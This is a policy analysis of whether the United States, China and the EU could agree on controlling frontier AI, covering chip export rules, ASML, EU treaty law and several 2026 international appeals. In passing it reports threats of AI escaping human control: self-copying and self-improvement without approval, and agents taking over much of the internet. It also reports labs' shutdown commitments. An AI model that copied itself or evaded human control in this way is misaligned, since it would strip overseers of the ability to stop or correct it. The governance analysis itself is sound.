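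Military use of AI divides the two governments even when they agree on a principle. The same data centre can train a model for customer service or for planning an attack, so Washington treats China's access to chips as a military question. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four American labs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Beijing could reasonably doubt that a limit on civilian labs would apply to the Pentagon's projects, and Washington would have similar doubts about China's army.

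Exempting military models would make an agreement easier to sign but would create an obvious way around it. The informal understanding about human involvement avoids this problem because it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from both countries could develop such scenarios together without disclosing their models.

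### Signs of movement

Americans are more cautious about AI than their president. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The question was not about a treaty with China, which some of these people might oppose. The Brussels Times cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. Much of that opposition comes from concern about electricity bills, so it could slow American labs without creating support for an agreement.

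Public pressure on Beijing is probably weaker. GZERO Media lists popular support for AI among the areas in which China leads.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January in the November 2026 midterm elections, which should make domestic AI regulation easier to pass. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But GZERO Media expects the new majorities to favour stricter chip controls too, so Congress could be more willing to limit American labs but less willing to offer China concessions. Trump can also veto bills, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

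Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This addresses the danger that most worries staff at American labs. The proposal shows that some Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI, but their government has not adopted it.

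People close to the Chinese government have mostly argued for more talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). By that measure the two governments have made little progress on AI, since they have not yet published a procedure for the incident channel.

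### Is an agreement out of reach?

Even if both presidents sincerely want people to control AI, each has reason to think that delay will improve his country's position. The limits that American lab staff want are aimed mainly at automated AI research, which Chinese leaders seem to consider a remote prospect. China would probably ask for chips in return, but Congress is moving to restrict chip exports further. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so even a successful negotiation might produce a promise that lasts only two years.

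The Indian Express also considers limits on capability unlikely, because both companies and countries are afraid to slow down alone. It expects cooperation on incidents first, and then perhaps common methods of testing models.

The case for optimism is that these calculations could change quickly. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, though they trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. An accident with a Chinese model, or evidence that Chinese labs had begun to automate their own research, could make the danger seem much more immediate to Beijing. An agreement could also start with less than a full halt. Both governments already want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a joint rule on testing and securing such models would limit labs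 without settling which country is ahead.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was not necessary yet. In her view, Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. They have largely done that, but neither has yet said what he would give up.

The United States could use the new chip rule to try a limited agreement with China. American officials will review licence applications "on a case-by-case basis", according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They could therefore let a Chinese lab use a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore on condition that it tested its models for agreed dangers and let neutral inspectors monitor the chips. China would get computing capacity, the United States could cut it off if the lab broke the terms, and neither would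 have to admit inspectors to its own territory. Beijing would probably want a matching commitment from an American lab. The trial could go ahead without a treaty, unless Congress first writes stricter controls into law.

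## What could the EU contribute, and could it be left out?

The United States and China have begun talking without the EU. Unless the EU helps write an agreement, it may eventually have to decide whether to join one that the other two wrote.

A party that joins an agreement late can still have bargaining power. American and Soviet diplomats drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Five members of the European Community, including West Germany and Italy, signed it but did not ratify it until 1975, after the IAEA had agreed to share inspections with the Community's nuclear inspectors. They could hold out because the treaty would have been much less useful without West Germany. An AI agreement would mainly restrain American and Chinese labs, so the United States and China could wait longer for European signatures.

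Including the EU early in negotiations would help most where an agreement might conflict with European law. A US–China procedure might require a lab to keep an incident secret when the AI Act required it to tell the Commission. American and Chinese officials might also approve a model that the Commission then ordered off the European market. If the EU took part, negotiators could settle such conflicts beforehand, but they would work more slowly because 27 governments would have views on the text.

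### What the European market is worth

Any lab that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people has to follow the AI Act, but a lab can also choose not to sell there. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it may not have lost more than its European users did. Control over market access also gives the EU little influence over a model that a lab uses only internally, and even less over Chinese models that Europeans have already downloaded.

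The US government can withhold access too. In June 2026 an order meant to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models made the company suspend them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", and leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted models. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

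The EU's market gives it commercial leverage, because American labs need foreign customers to help pay for their next models. But European governments want those models now, partly to defend their own networks, so it is hard for them to threaten a ban while asking for permission to buy.

### Experience with binding rules

The Commission has only been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier models since August 2026, so it has little enforcement experience there. It has spent much longer enforcing competition law against American technology companies, in cases that often take years.

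The EU's written guidance may be more useful to negotiators. In 2025 independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Commission that sets out how a lab can assess systemic risks, protect its models and report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Negotiators could copy parts of the code into an annex, and three of the leading labs would already know how to comply.

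The White House, however, dislikes European technology rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. American officials would probably resist anything that looked like the AI Act. Negotiators could take similar provisions from California's law, though the White House has opposed state AI laws as well.

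### How much influence does ASML give?

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and national authorities, not the EU, decide where it may sell them. An EU regulation lists the goods with military uses that need an export licence, but national authorities issue the licences, and a member state can add its own controls for reasons of public security. In 2023, the Netherlands added controls on some of ASML's older but still advanced machines.

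American pressure has shaped these decisions. In 2019, after lobbying by the US government, the Dutch government allowed ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China to lapse, and ASML has never delivered one there. The machines also contain American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so US export law can apply directly to some of the machines.

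This leaves Europe with less bargaining power than ASML's monopoly suggests. It cannot threaten to withhold machines that China already cannot buy. It could offer to sell them in return for Chinese compliance, but only if Washington agreed. Europe could in theory refuse to sell machines to the factories that make chips for American labs. Those factories would keep using the machines they have, so the refusal would take years to have much effect. In the meantime, ASML would lose its largest customers, and the Netherlands would be in a dispute with the United States, which guarantees its security.

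ASML could be more useful in carrying out an agreement than in pressuring anyone to accept one. The company knows where it has installed its machines, and its engineers visit them regularly for maintenance, which would help inspectors confirm that nobody was running an undeclared factory for advanced chips. If governments wanted to cap chip production, limiting sales of new machines would be one of the simpler ways. The Dutch government would want a large say in either arrangement, and might not want the other 26 EU members to use the country's most valuable company as leverage.

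### Host, tester or mediator

France has hosted more AI meetings than the EU itself. The Paris summit of February 2025 failed to gain the support of the United States or, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, the United Kingdom. In November 2026, Macron brought together several heads of government, Scott Bessent, and executives from seven AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) mentions no one from China or the European Commission among those present.

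That meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call. According to the French presidency, it was the first to bring together commitments from AI companies to support a coordinated international response. The labs promised to give qualified independent experts access to their models and to have a way of shutting the models down. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection and to consider a special mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents. These promises resemble the terms of a mild licensing agreement, but the declaration does not require labs to wait for anyone's approval.

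The Commission can legally demand access to a model on the European market, whereas the British institute, which has more experience of testing, has to ask. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. British specialists could test models that the Commission obtained. But an American order like the one in June might stop foreign testers as well as foreign customers, and then neither European law nor British expertise would help much.

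The EU is less suited to mediating between the United States and China, because it regulates the American labs, wants its own share of the industry, and most of its members are American military allies. Singapore or Switzerland would have fewer conflicts of interest.

### Who could sign?

The EU can sign treaties in its own name. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights alongside the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the UK Government's *FST letter on AI governance*. The convention excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply it to national security, so it avoided the questions that would be hardest in a three-power agreement.

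Before negotiating a binding agreement, the Commission would ask for permission from the Council, which represents the member governments. The Council would give the Commission instructions and later decide whether to sign. The European Parliament would have to consent before the Council could give final approval, because Parliament helps make the EU's laws on AI. The Council can take most of these decisions with the votes of 15 of the 27 governments, if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population, but foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity. A member state or an EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice whether the planned treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds it incompatible, the EU cannot join unless either the planned treaty or the EU's founding treaties are changed.

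Whether the member states must also sign depends on what the agreement covers. Only the EU can make a treaty that would affect common rules it has already adopted. A treaty on testing and reporting for models sold in Europe would probably fall into this category. If the treaty also covers matters the member states have kept for themselves, each of them normally has to ratify it.

| What the agreement requires | Who would probably have to commit |
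|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports for models on the European market | The EU |
| Limits on exports of chip-making machines | The EU, with the Netherlands issuing licences |
| Foreign inspectors in civilian data centres | The EU and the member states |
| Limits on military AI, or inspections of military sites | The member states |

Ratification by every member state can take many years. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025. But most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017. An AI agreement could start the same way, though the United States and China might not want to open their data centres in return for a provisional commitment.

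The most serious limit on the EU concerns armies and intelligence services. Its founding treaties leave national security to each member state and let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act exempts military systems. The Commission therefore could not promise American or Chinese inspectors access to a French military data centre. Only France could promise that, and it would have reasons to refuse because it is a nuclear power with its own military AI programme.

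Europe has had a similar division in its nuclear inspections for decades. European inspectors check civilian nuclear material throughout the EU, including in France, but have no authority over material intended for defence. This arrangement could be a model for a European AI inspectorate that worked alongside an international one at civilian sites. The United States and China would still have to decide whether to accept an agreement that left out Europe's military computing, which is small at present.

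A treaty would also need a clause allowing the EU to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention admit only states, while the Paris climate agreement lets the EU join alongside its member states. A simple commitment to share incident warnings might not need a treaty, but the Commission could not make it alone. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission needs the Council's approval before signing a non-binding agreement with another country.

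### The call of September 2026

The European governments that most want an international body have already said so in public. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal during the annual UN meetings in New York. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) addresses a different demand to each of three groups:

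1. Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region obtain expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

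Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the appeal gives the institution no right to inspect anyone. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The appeal also doesn't propose a slowdown.

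Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed the first version of the appeal, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories outside the EU included Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had not signed. Neither had Japan, India or western Europe's two nuclear powers, the United Kingdom and France.

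Von der Leyen's signature makes the EU look more united than it is. Only eight EU members were on the first list of signatories: Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia and Estonia. Together they have about 38% of the EU's population, and the Council would need 15 countries with 65% of the population to open negotiations. The governments that did not sign are not necessarily opposed. France called for many of the same things in its own declaration in November, so it may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

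### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the appeal, but the next day he told the UN that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He presented Britain as an honest broker. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

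Burnham wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would cover human control of AI systems, transparency from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. None of these parts would limit the size of the models labs could train. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

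The G20 has the right members, since the United States, China and the EU all have their own seats. A set of principles would also not need approval by the US Senate or ratification by 27 European countries. But the comparison with 2008 makes the plan look more workable than it is. At that time, governments had just rescued their banks at great expense, and they already had bank regulators who could apply new rules. Most G20 governments have nobody who could apply rules to a frontier lab. Britain is postponing its own AI law until it has sought an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore be asking other countries to accept standards that it has not yet made binding on its own companies.

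The United States is the larger obstacle. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. The United States skipped the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, which mentioned AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The other members adopted the declaration anyway. In Manchester, they could likewise adopt a compact without the United States, but it would leave out most frontier development.

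The timetable is slow as well. Amodei warned that AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months of September 2026, a period that ends before the Manchester summit begins. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until then, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An early agreement on how to test models would therefore be more useful than a complete compact at the end of 2027.

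Under the British plan, the Commission would take part in the negotiations, but Britain would chair them and its institute would write the first draft of the standards. The EU could offer its code of practice as a rival draft, or work with Britain on a common one.

### Could the middle powers build their own?

The middle powers could try to develop frontier AI together if the talks failed or excluded them. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a joint project because they think a country that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing access to them, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. The American order of June 2026, issued seven months after they wrote this, made the risk of losing access much less hypothetical.

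Their case for feasibility depends on middle powers pooling their resources. They expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. No single middle power could comfortably keep paying these costs. The EU has planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, as part of more than €20 billion in commitments. If all 500,000 chips were as fast as H100s and worked together at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days. That exceeds all the proposed strict thresholds, so if the project succeeded, every halt agreement would affect it.

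The EU's plans are less impressive when compared with what the leaders spend. Its commitments would pay for roughly one leading cluster at 2028 prices, and leading labs will want more than one. In June 2026 the Commission was still presenting plans for gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever methods can partly make up for a lack of chips, as DeepSeek showed. But DeepSeek still trailed the best American models, and Chinese labs have had considerably more computing capacity than European ones.

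Talent might be easier to find. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or now work in a country other than the United States or China. Europe could recruit fewer than that, because the count includes people who left home long ago and have well-paid jobs in California.

The project would also depend on American goodwill, at least at first, because most of its chips would come from Nvidia. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members. Washington could impose similar caps if it saw the project as a threat.

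European leaders are so far pursuing something more modest. In December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, persuaded eight companies, including ASML, Mistral, Airbus and Siemens, to work on joint AI projects, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). The projects may help European industry, but the companies did not announce a common frontier lab. Macron also said that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power for data centres, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. That would be enough electricity for a joint project if the data centres were built.

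Cooperation on testing would be much cheaper. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A shared testing body would not protect its members from losing access to American models, but it could give them something both large powers might eventually need, without adding another competitor to the race.

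### Could the two powers manage without Europe?

An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that Europe is absent from the talks that matter. Von der Leyen endorsed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September, and the leaders' appeal followed five days later, but neither visibly affected the Trump–Xi summit that week. The article predicts that the United States and China will handle their incidents between themselves and lead separate groups of friendly countries, while the EU regulates products it does not make.

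An incident channel between the United States and China can work without the EU, and so can a promise to keep weapons under human control. An agreement on testing models before release would be more awkward without the EU, because American labs would have to satisfy the European Commission anyway and would probably prefer one set of tests to two.

A halt would put the most pressure on both the EU and the two powers. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips, and Europe makes almost none of its own. The United States and China could therefore make refusal very damaging for the EU. But they would also want ASML to stop selling machines to anyone outside the agreement and to report where its existing machines were, and they would want assurance that no one was using a European gigafactory to train models that their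 own labs were barred from training. The EU would have its best chance of obtaining a vote before it promised ASML's cooperation or gave that assurance.
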